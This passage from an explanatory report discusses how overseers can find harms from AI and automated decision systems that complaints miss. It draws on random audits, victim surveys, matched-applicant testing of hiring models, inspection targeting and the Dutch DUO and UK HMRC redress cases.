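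Reviewers can also have a reason to find few errors. In food assistance, states review their own cases and send the results to the federal government. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program’s Quality Control System* (2023) recounts that federal officials examined the review systems of all 53 state agencies in 2015 and 2016 and could validate only 11. More than half of the agencies had used committees to discuss and reduce errors before submitting the reviews. Some reviewers adjusted a household's income to bring it closer to the figure the state had originally used.

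States could earn bonuses for low error rates, which gave them a financial reason to underreport errors. The data were so unreliable that the government could not calculate a national payment error rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016. Eight states later settled with the Justice Department over allegations that they had introduced bias into their reviews. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service has since regained confidence in the data, and Congress has abolished the bonuses. The cases had been chosen at random throughout, but random selection could not prevent bias in how they were reviewed.

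An AI company that samples its own conversations has a similar interest in the outcome. Outside reviewers could recheck a random sample of the company's labels without seeing the original verdicts. They could then use the differences to correct the estimate, just as human labels are used to correct a grader.

Even disinterested experts will disagree about some cases. When OpenAI asked mental health clinicians to judge whether its models' replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. When a harm is hard to define, publishing the range of estimates different reviewers would give is more informative than settling each case by majority vote and reporting a single number.

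### Privacy

Random audits expose the cases of people who, unlike complainants, did not choose to show them to anyone. The conversations most worth reviewing, those about suicide or delusions, are also among the ones users would least want a stranger to read.

Regulations require random audits of unemployment claims, and investigators may contact claimants' former employers. AI companies have mostly tried to limit human reading of users' conversations. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used models to classify a random sample of messages that no researcher read. To check the classifications, they compared the models' labels with human labels on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

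That protects ChatGPT's users, but it weakens the check, because people who agree to publish their conversations may write about different things than other users do, and the models may make different mistakes on those conversations. The guarantee behind prediction-powered inference holds only when the human labels come from a random sample of the conversations whose harm rate is being estimated.

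Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) has a model summarise conversations without identifying details, group similar summaries, and drop any group that comes from too few users. This last step makes individuals harder to recognise, but it could also leave out a rare harm, or a common harm in a rarely used language.

Asking users for consent case by case would bring back the original selection problem, because those who agree may differ from those who refuse. A better compromise may be to let a few vetted reviewers read a small random sample with identifying details removed. Stratified sampling helps keep the sample small, since a few thousand conversations chosen with a grader can reveal more about a rare harm than many times that number chosen without one. Companies would still have to tell users about these reviews, and some users may then stop confiding in the chatbot.

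### Cases missing from the list

A random sample can include only cases that are on the list it is drawn from. The U.S. Department of Labor checks for missing cases by comparing the number of denials on each state's sampling list with the number implied by other official reports. If the two differ too much, the department warns that the results may not apply to all denials. An overseer of a hiring tool could similarly compare the number of applicants in the tool's log with the number of applications the employer received.

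A few missing files can change a sample's error rate only slightly. Of the 7,887 valid monetary denials that states sampled in 2024, investigators had not completed 142, or 1.8%, when the department compiled its figures. If 11% of the completed cases were improper, the rate for the whole sample would be between 10.8% (if none of the missing cases were improper) and 12.6% (if all of them were).

The gaps in AI records are often larger and less random. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, users who said they were under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts banned for misuse. These exclusions had good reasons, but a sample drawn from the remaining conversations could not include a teenager who becomes attached to a chatbot, or an adult who deletes an embarrassing conversation after acting on its advice.

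Audits of benefit systems can also miss people who drop out. The unemployment audits exclude denied claims that the worker has withdrawn, because they leave no denial to investigate. Other people drop out before the state decides anything. If a man reads on an automated form that he probably doesn't qualify and closes the page, there is no denial to sample. If the form was wrong, auditors wouldn't find the mistake even by reinvestigating every denial in the state.

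## Surveys and test cases for harms that leave no usable record

An auditor would never see the case of the man who gave up on the automated benefits form, but an interviewer could ask him what happened. Other harms appear in the operator's files, but a reviewer would not recognise them. A message that frightens a teenager may look harmless to a stranger, and a chatbot's advice may look sensible until the user acts on it a month later. Researchers can find some of these harms by surveying people. Testers can find others by submitting invented applications or questions to a system and comparing the results.

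### The crime survey as a model

Police files contain only the crimes that somebody reported or the police saw. The US National Crime Victimization Survey also captures unreported crimes by interviewing a random sample of households about which crimes they have suffered and whether the police learned of each one. The answers give a harm rate and a reporting rate from the same people.

*Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that people aged 12 or over suffered 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people in 2024. The police learned of 11.2 of these, or 48%, and of 30% of property crimes.

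| Share reported to the police | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72.4% | 75.0% |
| Robbery | 42.4% | 73.4% |
| Burglary and trespassing | 42.7% | 40.7% |
| Simple assault | 40.9% | 40.4% |
| Other household theft | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Rape and sexual assault | 46.0% | 23.6% |

Other household thefts were nearly 13 times as common as vehicle thefts in 2024, but only about four times as common among thefts reported to the police. Victims probably report stolen cars more often because their insurers expect it.

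Interviewers also ask people who did not go to the police why they didn't. Tapp and Coen mention fear of reprisal, reluctance to get the offender into trouble, doubt that the police would or could help, and a belief that the crime was personal or trivial.

A survey needs many respondents because only those who were harmed count toward the reporting rate. Suppose 2,000 people answer a survey about an AI benefits system, 100 say it wrongly denied them money, and 20 of those say they appealed. The harm rate is 5%, give or take about one percentage point, and the reporting rate is 20%, give or take eight percentage points.

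The crime survey normally covers about 240,000 people. In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs it, gave half the sample a new questionnaire, so the table's 2024 figures come from the other half. The smaller sample may explain some of the large changes from 2023. The share of robberies reported rose by 31 percentage points, and the share of rapes and sexual assaults reported fell by 22. Both changes were statistically significant, but a table with many comparisons will usually contain a few that are significant by chance.

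### How wording and memory change the answer

The split sample also tested how to ask about crime. The bureau assigned the two questionnaires at random, so apart from chance, any difference in the results comes from the questionnaires and how interviewers used them. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports 28.7 violent crimes per 1,000 people for 2024 with the new questionnaire, 23% more than with the old one. The estimate for rape and sexual assault was 62% higher with the new questionnaire.

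A questionnaire that uncovers more crimes can also change the reporting rate. If the police had learned of none of the additional violent crimes, the share reported in 2024 would have been 39% (11.2/28.7) instead of 48%. The preliminary figures for 2025 do not include reporting rates, so the 2024 rates are the latest, and they come from a questionnaire the bureau has since retired. An overseer tracking an AI harm over time should keep the wording fixed, or run the old and new versions side by side as the bureau did.

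Respondents also forget events or misdate them. Crime survey interviewers ask about the previous six months. Asking about a shorter period relies less on memory but captures fewer events, so the survey needs a larger sample.

The recall period can also obscure changes over time. Asher notes in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey* that the FBI estimated a fall of nearly 19% in vehicle thefts in 2024, while the survey found little change. One possible reason is that the survey assigns crimes to the year of the interview, so its 2024 figures include some from the second half of 2023. Similarly, if a company replaced a faulty AI model in January, a survey in June could still collect answers about the old one.

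### What Instagram's users experienced and what they reported

Meta has used surveys to find harms on Instagram that its reporting tools missed. The results became public partly through Arturo Bejar, a former head of user safety engineering at Facebook who returned as a consultant from 2019 to 2021. In October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the gap between what users said in surveys and what they reported.

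*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Bejar, 2023) reports that 51% of Instagram users said they had had a bad experience in the past week. Of those, 1% reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. At these rates, about 5,100 of every million users would report a bad experience and about 100 would get the content removed.

The survey behind these figures defined a bad experience very broadly. Instagram (2024) explained the method in slides that later became an exhibit in a lawsuit. In summer 2021, researchers asked a random sample of users about five issues each, chosen at random from a list of 22. The list included bullying, self-harm and unwanted sexual advances, but also too many ads, an app that froze and posts that too few people saw. At least one of the five issues had affected 51.6% of respondents in the past week, which is presumably the source of Bejar's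 51%.

Someone annoyed by ads has no offending post to report, so the 1% probably understates how often people report serious harm. But since nobody answered questions about all 22 issues, more than 51.6% must have experienced at least one.

In his email Bejar wrote that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. The research team later revised this to 13%. Bejar (2023), in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, explains that the first figure was mistakenly calculated as a share of the teenagers who had had some bad experience, rather than of all teenagers surveyed. Instagram's slides give a different account of who was asked their age, but they support the correction. They show that 54.1% of respondents aged 13 to 15 had at least one issue, and 54.1% of 24.4% is 13.2%.

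The 1% reporting rate covers users of all ages and all 22 issues. If it also held for teenagers who received unwanted advances, about 130 of every 1,000 users aged 13 to 15 would receive one in a week, and one or two would report it. The real number of reports could be higher or lower. Bejar testified that, as far as he and the teenagers he knew could tell, Instagram in September 2023 still had no way for a minor to report that a conversation contained an unwanted sexual advance.

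Some people acted without complaining. Respondents who had experienced an issue most often blocked or muted the account, and next most often closed Instagram. Talking to a parent or close friend was one of the least common responses. A company could count blocks, but a block does not show what the other person did.

Teenagers were willing to use a tool that fitted their situation. During Bejar's first period at Facebook, his team rewrote the questions that teenagers saw when they asked for help, and tested the wording with teenagers. The share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed the process rose from 11% to 82%, even though the final version had more steps and covered more problems.

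### Why reading the messages would not have been enough

Moderators reading a random sample of Instagram messages would have missed many of the harms because the messages would have looked harmless to them. Bejar testified that in half of the experiences teenagers described as most intense, outside observers saw nothing objectionable in the content. Well over 90% of the issues people reported did not break company policy. Bejar gave the example of a comment telling his 16-year-old daughter, who had posted about cars, to "get back to the kitchen". It upset her deeply, but he considered it far from a violation.

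Meta's main public measure, prevalence, is based on content that breaks the company's rules, so it could fall while users' experiences stayed the same. The survey counts whatever respondents consider bullying or an unwanted advance, but two people may judge the same message differently.

In a March 2025 deposition, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). He has a point about definitions and memory, and the mistaken 24.4% shows how easily an error can enter the analysis. But teenagers usually know best whether an advance was unwanted, and Meta's researchers had anticipated one of the memory problems. They let respondents answer that something had happened "more than 7 days ago", so that people with an older experience to mention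 would not place it in the past week.

Mosseri also said the company does not generally share survey results. Outsiders need their own data to check a company's figures. *Measurement of American adolescents’ experiences of online harms* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey developed for this kind of monitoring, because earlier research seldom allowed comparisons between platforms.

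### AI harms that respondents cannot recognise

Surveys work less well when people do not know that AI affected them. In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Of these, 67% reported experiencing some form of AI-generated harm at least a few times, and 39% many times. The most commonly reported harms were false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%).

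The 67% is hard to interpret as a harm rate. The institute describes people as having "experienced" or "encountered" these harms, so the figure may combine people who scrolled past an obvious deepfake with people who lost their savings. Respondents may also have misjudged whether AI was involved, since a scam email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

People can see all three of the most common harms. Only 18% of respondents had heard of AI being used to assess welfare eligibility, and 24% had heard of it being used to assess loan applicants. A person wrongly refused a benefit by such a system would probably not mention AI in an interview.

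Interviewers can avoid part of this problem by asking about events instead of AI. They might ask whether someone applied for a benefit, what the decision was, what reason the agency gave in its letter and whether they appealed. With consent, researchers could match the answers to the agency's records of which decisions involved a model. An operator could also sample people from its own log and contact them later. An insurer that denied nursing care, for example, could ask patients two months afterwards where they went and how they fared, because its files would not show this.

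Survey results can also help researchers estimate how many people a harm could reach. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating how many people are exposed to fraud with cloned voices by multiplying the number of people in each age group by the share who say they have encountered scams.

Most surveys can't reliably measure rare harms. If a harm affected one person in 1,000, a sample of 3,513 would contain three or four cases, and mistaken answers could easily outnumber them, just as false flags outnumber real cases when an AI grader looks for rare harms.

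### People whom surveys miss

Surveys cannot reach everyone, and the people they miss may have been harmed more often. The crime survey excludes homicide because it relies on interviews with victims, and it does not cover children under 12. Instagram surveyed its users, so it would have missed a girl who had deleted the app because of harassment.

Many people who are asked do not answer. In 2025, 53% of eligible households took part in the crime survey, as did 78% of eligible people within them, according to Truman and Tapp. So the bureau interviewed roughly 41% of the people it hoped to reach. Lohr puts the share at about 49% for 2024 in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (2025), and notes that the survey's confidence intervals do not cover errors from non-response or faulty answers.

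Suppose 49% of people answer a survey about an AI system, and 5% of those who answer report a harm. If the rate among those who don't answer is 10%, the true overall rate is about 7.6%. A larger sample would not correct this underestimate, just as it would not correct reviewers' mistakes in an audit.

The Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed extra people with low digital skills, on low incomes, or of Black or Asian ethnicity, because surveys often leave these groups out. The extra respondents make estimates for those groups more precise, but they do not remove the bias if the people with low digital skills who agree to answer differ from those who refuse. Of the people the researchers invited, 62% took part, and all of them had already agreed to join a survey panel.

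### Sending matched applicants

A rejected applicant cannot tell a survey interviewer whether the employer would have called her back if she had a different name. Testers can find out by sending real employers equally strong applications that differ in one randomly assigned characteristic and comparing the responses.

The best-known hiring test is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to about 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago, and assigned each a name common among either white or Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The impact ratio is 0.67, well below the 0.8 warning line. A name may also suggest social class, so employers may not have been reacting to race alone.

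Tests of human recruiters need many applications because chance affects every response. If employers contact 25% of one group and 23% of the other, testers need about 7,000 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. They found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, and a minority of the companies accounted for much of the gap.

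### Testing an AI model

Testing a model is easier than testing a human recruiter, who would become suspicious on receiving the same résumé twice under different names. If a model keeps no memory between requests, testers can send it the same résumé twice and change only the name. They still have to repeat each test, since many models give varying answers to an identical request.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues used this approach to test five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models scored about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with apparent race and sex assigned at random. They gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences could change the hiring chances of otherwise similar candidates by one to three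 percentage points.

A test that compared applicants only by race could have missed some of this, because higher scores for Black women would partly cancel out lower scores for Black men. Companies have since replaced all five models with newer ones, which may behave differently. The study also used the researchers' own instructions, while a hiring product may add other instructions, filters and human checks.

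Such a test can show that a system treats two otherwise identical applications differently, but not how many real people the system harmed. That number depends on who applies, what their applications contain and how much weight the employer gives the score.

Matched tests can also miss a disparity caused by something other than the characteristic they vary. Suppose a tool rejects everyone with a six-month gap in employment and accepts everyone else. Each pair of invented applicants has the same work history, so the man and the woman always get the same result. But if 10% of real male applicants and 30% of real female applicants have such a gap, the tool selects 90% of the men and 70% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.78 that only the records of real applicants would reveal.

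Some tests need no matched pair because the testers already know the right answer. The State Comptroller's auditors knew where 311 operators should have sent their test calls. Testers could enter invented households into an automated benefits form and count how often it discourages those that qualify for help. That would expose the fault that made the man close the page. Finding out how many real applicants gave up would still require a survey.

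### What outside testers are allowed to do

In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a Black housing tester could sue a landlord who had falsely told her that no flats were available, even though she had not intended to rent one.

Testers of online systems have less certain protection. Many websites forbid false accounts, and researchers who wanted to create them to study discrimination on job sites feared prosecution under the federal anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington concluded that merely breaking a site's terms of service would not violate that law. A company can still close the accounts and may be able to sue for breach of contract.

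Testers also need access to the system as people encounter it. They may be able to reach an employer's hiring tool only by applying for a real job, which takes up recruiters' time, and a video interview is hard to fake hundreds of times. To submit a benefits form for an invented applicant, a tester may have to declare that false information is true, which could be an offence, so outside researchers would need the agency's permission. A regulator with legal powers could instead require a test version of the live system, but would have to check that the two behave alike.

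## Dividing review effort between complaints and random checks

A regulator with legal powers could use all of these methods, but its staff can review only so many cases. Reviewing randomly chosen files leaves them less time for people who have asked for help. People who complain have a strong claim on that time. They are waiting for an answer, often know facts missing from the file, and are more likely than others to have suffered harm. In both health insurance and unemployment insurance, contested denials were wrong more often than uncontested ones.

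### What a random share costs

Suppose an overseer can review 1,000 cases a year. It has more than 1,000 complaints waiting and a list of 90,000 uncontested cases. Reviewers find harm in 30% of complaints and 2% of uncontested cases, although the overseer does not know the 2% figure in advance. The table shows the expected results of four ways to divide the reviews.

| Complaints reviewed | Random cases reviewed | Harmed people found | 95% range for harm among the 90,000 |
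|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 300 | No estimate |
| 950 | 50 | 286 | 50 to 9,600 |
| 800 | 200 | 244 | 500 to 4,500 |
| 600 | 400 | 188 | 800 to 3,500 |

With an 800/200 split, the overseer finds 240 harmed people through complaints and four through random checks, 56 fewer in total than if it reviewed only complaints. But finding four in 200 suggests that about 1,800 of the 90,000 people who never complained were harmed. Even the low end of the range, 500, is more than the 300 people the overseer would find by reviewing only complaints all year.

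That knowledge justifies missing the 56 complainers only if somebody acts on it. If the operator could correct all 1,800 cases, the random reviews would need to raise the chance of such a correction by just over 3 percentage points (56/1,800) to be worthwhile. If a correction would reach only a third of the 1,800, they would need to raise it by about 9 points. If people with more at stake are more likely to complain, so that each missed complainer counts for five silent people, the increase needed when all 1,800 can be corrected rises from 3 points to 16. The overseer should stay with complaints if the operator would ignore the estimate, or if complaints have already exposed the same fault.

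The loss may be smaller than 56 people. If staff can pick out the 200 least promising complaints, and only 10% of those involve harm, replacing them with random cases means finding 16 fewer harmed people. But staff may misjudge a badly written complaint from someone with a good case. Some overseers have no queue of complaints, so they lose nothing by making random checks. New York's hiring-tool law, for example, had produced two complaints in two years.

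The two kinds of review also work better together. Reviewers will rarely find a cause from four harmful cases, but with 240 they may see that a model keeps misreading one kind of payslip. They can then look for that kind of payslip in the random files to see how widespread the fault is.

### Workplace inspections

California has had a mixed system of workplace inspections for decades. According to ISHN's *Study*, an article in a safety trade magazine, a 1993 mandate required the state's safety inspectors to choose some workplaces at random, as well as those where complaints or problems prompted a visit. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) reports that random inspections there reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%.

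The same researchers studied a larger programme run by OSHA, the federal safety regulator. Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries and listed about 3,500 with the highest injury rates. If a local office could not inspect its whole list, software chose workplaces from it at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. They could estimate this because random selection left similar workplaces uninspected for comparison. Injuries often fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, and without that comparison OSHA could have attributed this fall to its inspections.

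The researchers then estimated what the same number of inspections would have achieved under other rules. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results.

| Workplaces chosen for inspection | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the past four years | 1.9 times |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times |
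| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 times |

Targeting therefore prevents more injuries than random selection, and using a simple average of past injuries works nearly as well as machine learning. But both methods depend on employers' records. Johnson and colleagues note that younger employees are less likely to report injuries to their employers, and smaller employers are less likely to report them to OSHA. OSHA checked a random sample of survey answers against employers' injury logs, but an injury that a worker never mentioned would appear in neither. The survey also excluded workplaces with fewer than 40 employees. Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that obey the rules and misses dangerous firms whose rates are low because of inaccurate reporting.

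### Tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to find unpaid tax and also estimate the total amount unpaid. It audits suspicious returns for the first task and about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year for the second. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether a single set of audits could do both. They used the random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known, to stand in for all tax returns, and selected 600 returns a year with each method they tested.

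| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Average bias of the estimate | Spread between runs (standard deviation) | Audits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, with about 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
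| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Choosing a tenth of the returns at random cost about 5% of the revenue and cut the bias by more than half. The third method, which Henderson and colleagues designed, removed nearly all of the bias. It gives every return some chance of selection and weights the results accordingly, so a return with a one in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000 returns.

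Those large weights make the third method's estimates erratic. They were right on average over 20 runs, but an agency gets only one. With bias and spread both counted, a single estimate would typically miss by about 31% with this method, 19% when the agency audits only the riskiest returns, 15% when it chooses entirely at random, and 10% with the simple mixture. Henderson and colleagues still favour their own method, because US government policy has called for unbiased estimates and because its errors, unlike bias, shrink as the number of audits grows. An AI overseer with only a few hundred reviews might do better with the mixture.

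Each simulation also began with two years of entirely random audits, so even the method that selected the riskiest returns had a representative sample to learn from. An overseer that starts from complaints has no such sample.

### Why a model trained on complaints repeats their gaps

A model trained to find cases that resemble past complaints learns to classify harmful decisions as acceptable if nobody contested them. The same happens when a benefits model is retrained on its own decisions.

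New inspections may not correct the mistake if past records determine where they take place. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) models one police officer covering two regions. Each day the officer picks a region at random, with odds proportional to the crimes recorded there so far, and discovers crime only in that region. If both regions have equal crime but the records start at 80 to 20, the officer can expect to keep making 80% of visits to the first region indefinitely. If the first region has even slightly more crime, its share of visits will drift towards 100%.

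Inspections not prompted by complaints can break the loop. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, combined 9.6 million reports to New York's 311 helpline with about a million city inspections of streets, parks, rats and other matters, excluding inspections made in response to reports. Predictions from a model trained on both sources correlated 5.3 times as strongly with real inspection results as predictions from a model trained on reports alone. The combined model's predictions may still have been inaccurate, since the correlation for reports alone may have been very low. But the combined model also beat one trained only on inspections, especially when inspections were scarce, so the reports contained useful information.

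An overseer that knows roughly how reporting varies can correct for it with less effort. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) suggests that many complaints from an area that usually under-reports may signal a more pressing problem than the same rate elsewhere. In the first example of two groups, a complaint from Group B would represent five times as many harmed people as one from Group A. But the overseer would still need outside evidence of the reporting rates.

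Replacing formal complaints with online comments does not solve the problem. Ho (2017), in *Equity in the Bureaucracy*, examined proposals to send food inspectors wherever restaurant reviews suggested trouble. Social media users are not typical of the population, so this would have moved inspections away from areas with more minority, immigrant and less educated residents.

### Correcting cases without waiting for requests

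Suppose the overseer's reviews show that a benefits model misreads payslips from people who are paid every four weeks. The operator can then search its records for every such payslip and decide those cases again, whether or not anyone has asked. A few random reviews could therefore help many of the 1,800.

DUO, the Dutch government's student finance agency, similarly gave each student who claimed to live away from home a risk score based on age, type of education and distance from their parents. The score used a simple points system, not modern AI. Staff then chose whom to investigate, and contractors visited the students' homes. Students whom DUO judged to be cheating had to repay money and sometimes pay a fine. In 2023 journalists reported that the checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background.

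The Dutch Ministry of Education's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament, reports researchers' findings that the scoring labelled students with a non-European migration background high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and that staff selected them for home visits six times as often. DUO had also checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017. Such samples can reveal a bad rule only if someone analyses them. A later evaluation did, and showed that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify their place in the score.

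In November 2024 the education minister decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand from these checks between 2012 and June 2023. The decision covered about 10,000 students, of whom 23 had asked DUO to reopen a closed case and about 80 had cases pending in court. More would probably have come forward later, but at that point a remedy only for those who sought one would have reached about 1% of the students. The minister also expected that reversing all the cases would be cheaper than handling requests one by one. According to DutchNews' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024), he wanted to learn from earlier repayment schemes, such as the one after the childcare benefit scandal.

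Redress was still expensive and slow. The ministry budgeted €47 million for refunds and €14 million to administer them, or about €1,400 per student. Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years* reports that DUO had to calculate each student's refund individually. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) describes a first payment of €200,000 shared among several dozen people. Old records were also a problem, because when the previous minister sent apologies in spring 2024, DUO could still use the data of only about 5,000 students.

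DUO could not decide the cases again on their merits because it could not lawfully use the evidence from the home visits and could not establish where someone had lived years earlier. The minister acknowledged that students who had deliberately cheated would also get their money back. Refunds do not help students whom DUO investigated and cleared. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that the government later set aside €80 million to pay up to €2,000 each to students who had gone through the discriminatory checks. That would cover 40,000 people at the maximum payment, so the scheme probably includes many who were never fined.

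HMRC corrected the errors in its child benefit crackdown less completely. It began rechecking every suspended claim after complaints grew, according to the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC suspended 23,794 claims and later confirmed 59% as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect. This is a more mixed picture than in the press accounts in which every family had wrongly lost the benefit. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not an automated system, made the decisions.

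In autumn 2025 HMRC ran a simplified version of the payroll check it had dropped and automatically reinstated 5,327 payments. The check did not clear about 8,700 other eligible claimants, perhaps because they were self-employed or had no job. Most of them presumably had to contact HMRC, which began to accept confirmation by telephone. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that in January 2026 HMRC treated 5,600 people who had not answered its letters or calls as having left the country. Some of the 38% may be eligible parents who never replied.

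People had to ask HMRC for compensation and show financial loss or distress. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 to 51 claimants. It told the auditors that complaints and compensation had remained low, but 51 payments are poor evidence of how much distress about 14,000 eligible families felt.

### Objections to random review

Random review spends money and attention on cases where nothing is wrong. In the IRS simulation, 53% of random audits changed nothing, compared with 37% of audits aimed at the riskiest returns. But random audits also improve the targeted ones, because the IRS uses the random results to train its risk model. Agencies under pressure may still cut random review first. Henderson and colleagues note that the number of random tax audits has been falling, which is a reason to set a minimum share in law, as California did for inspections.

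*OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) reports that California's random inspections caused no detectable harm to firms' survival, payroll or employment. This is evidence against an objection firms may raise, that unprovoked inspections disrupt honest businesses. Reviewing an AI system's logged decisions should be less disruptive than a factory safety inspection, though a small company may struggle to assemble the files. Random selection also makes evasion harder. An insurer could avoid complaints by approving only the patients who seem likely to appeal, but it couldn't predict which of its denials a reviewer would check.

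The intrusion of random checks on individuals is harder to dismiss. After DUO dropped the risk scores, it chose students for checks at random. This spread the burden more fairly, but investigators still visited the homes of students nobody suspected. An overseer of an AI system can avoid much of this intrusion because it is checking the system's decision. Reviewers could start with the file and contact the person only if they find signs of an error they can correct.

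Reviewers also make mistakes, and these distort a random sample more than a set of complaints. Suppose they wrongly find harm in 1% of harmless cases. Among 800 complaints, that adds about six false findings to 240 real ones. Among 200 random cases, it adds about two false findings to four real ones, which raises the estimate for the silent group from 1,800 to 2,700. The overseer can reduce the problem by having a second person check every finding of harm, which means about six files in the random sample. Rechecking some of the files judged harmless would catch harms the first reviewer missed.

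Ho's study of nearly 60,000 food inspections in the Seattle area suggests peer review as another safeguard. Inspectors differed in how strict they were overall and in how strict they were with Asian restaurants in particular. A randomised trial provided some evidence that peer review narrowed the differences specific to Asian restaurants.

### Cheaper ways to reach people who stay silent

An overseer that cannot afford random reviews can still reduce the harm to people who don't complain. For example, a regulator could extend Medicare Advantage's automatic outside review, which now follows only an unsuccessful appeal, to first denials in one high-stakes category, such as continued nursing care. The cost would depend on the number of denials, so the category would have to be narrow.

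Better notices cost less. HMRC had sent some claimants a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. When it restarted the crackdown in March 2026, it shortened the forms, gave people a month to prove their eligibility before stopping their payments, and followed up with calls and texts. The extra month matters most for people who are slow to reply, because they keep their income while HMRC tries to reach them. An AI operator's notice could name the system, state the facts it relied on and include a reply form with those facts filled in, so the person only has to correct them.

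Representatives can help people who are too ill, frightened or busy to complain. Hospitals already appeal for patients, and the EU's AI Act lets a charity or trade union complain to the authorities. But a charity usually knows only the people who have come to it. An ombudsman with access to uncontested decisions could challenge doubtful ones without waiting for a client.

These measures may raise the reporting rate, but complaint counts alone would not show whether the measures had reduced the harm. Even a small random sample, drawn the same way before and after the measures were introduced, would help the overseer find out.
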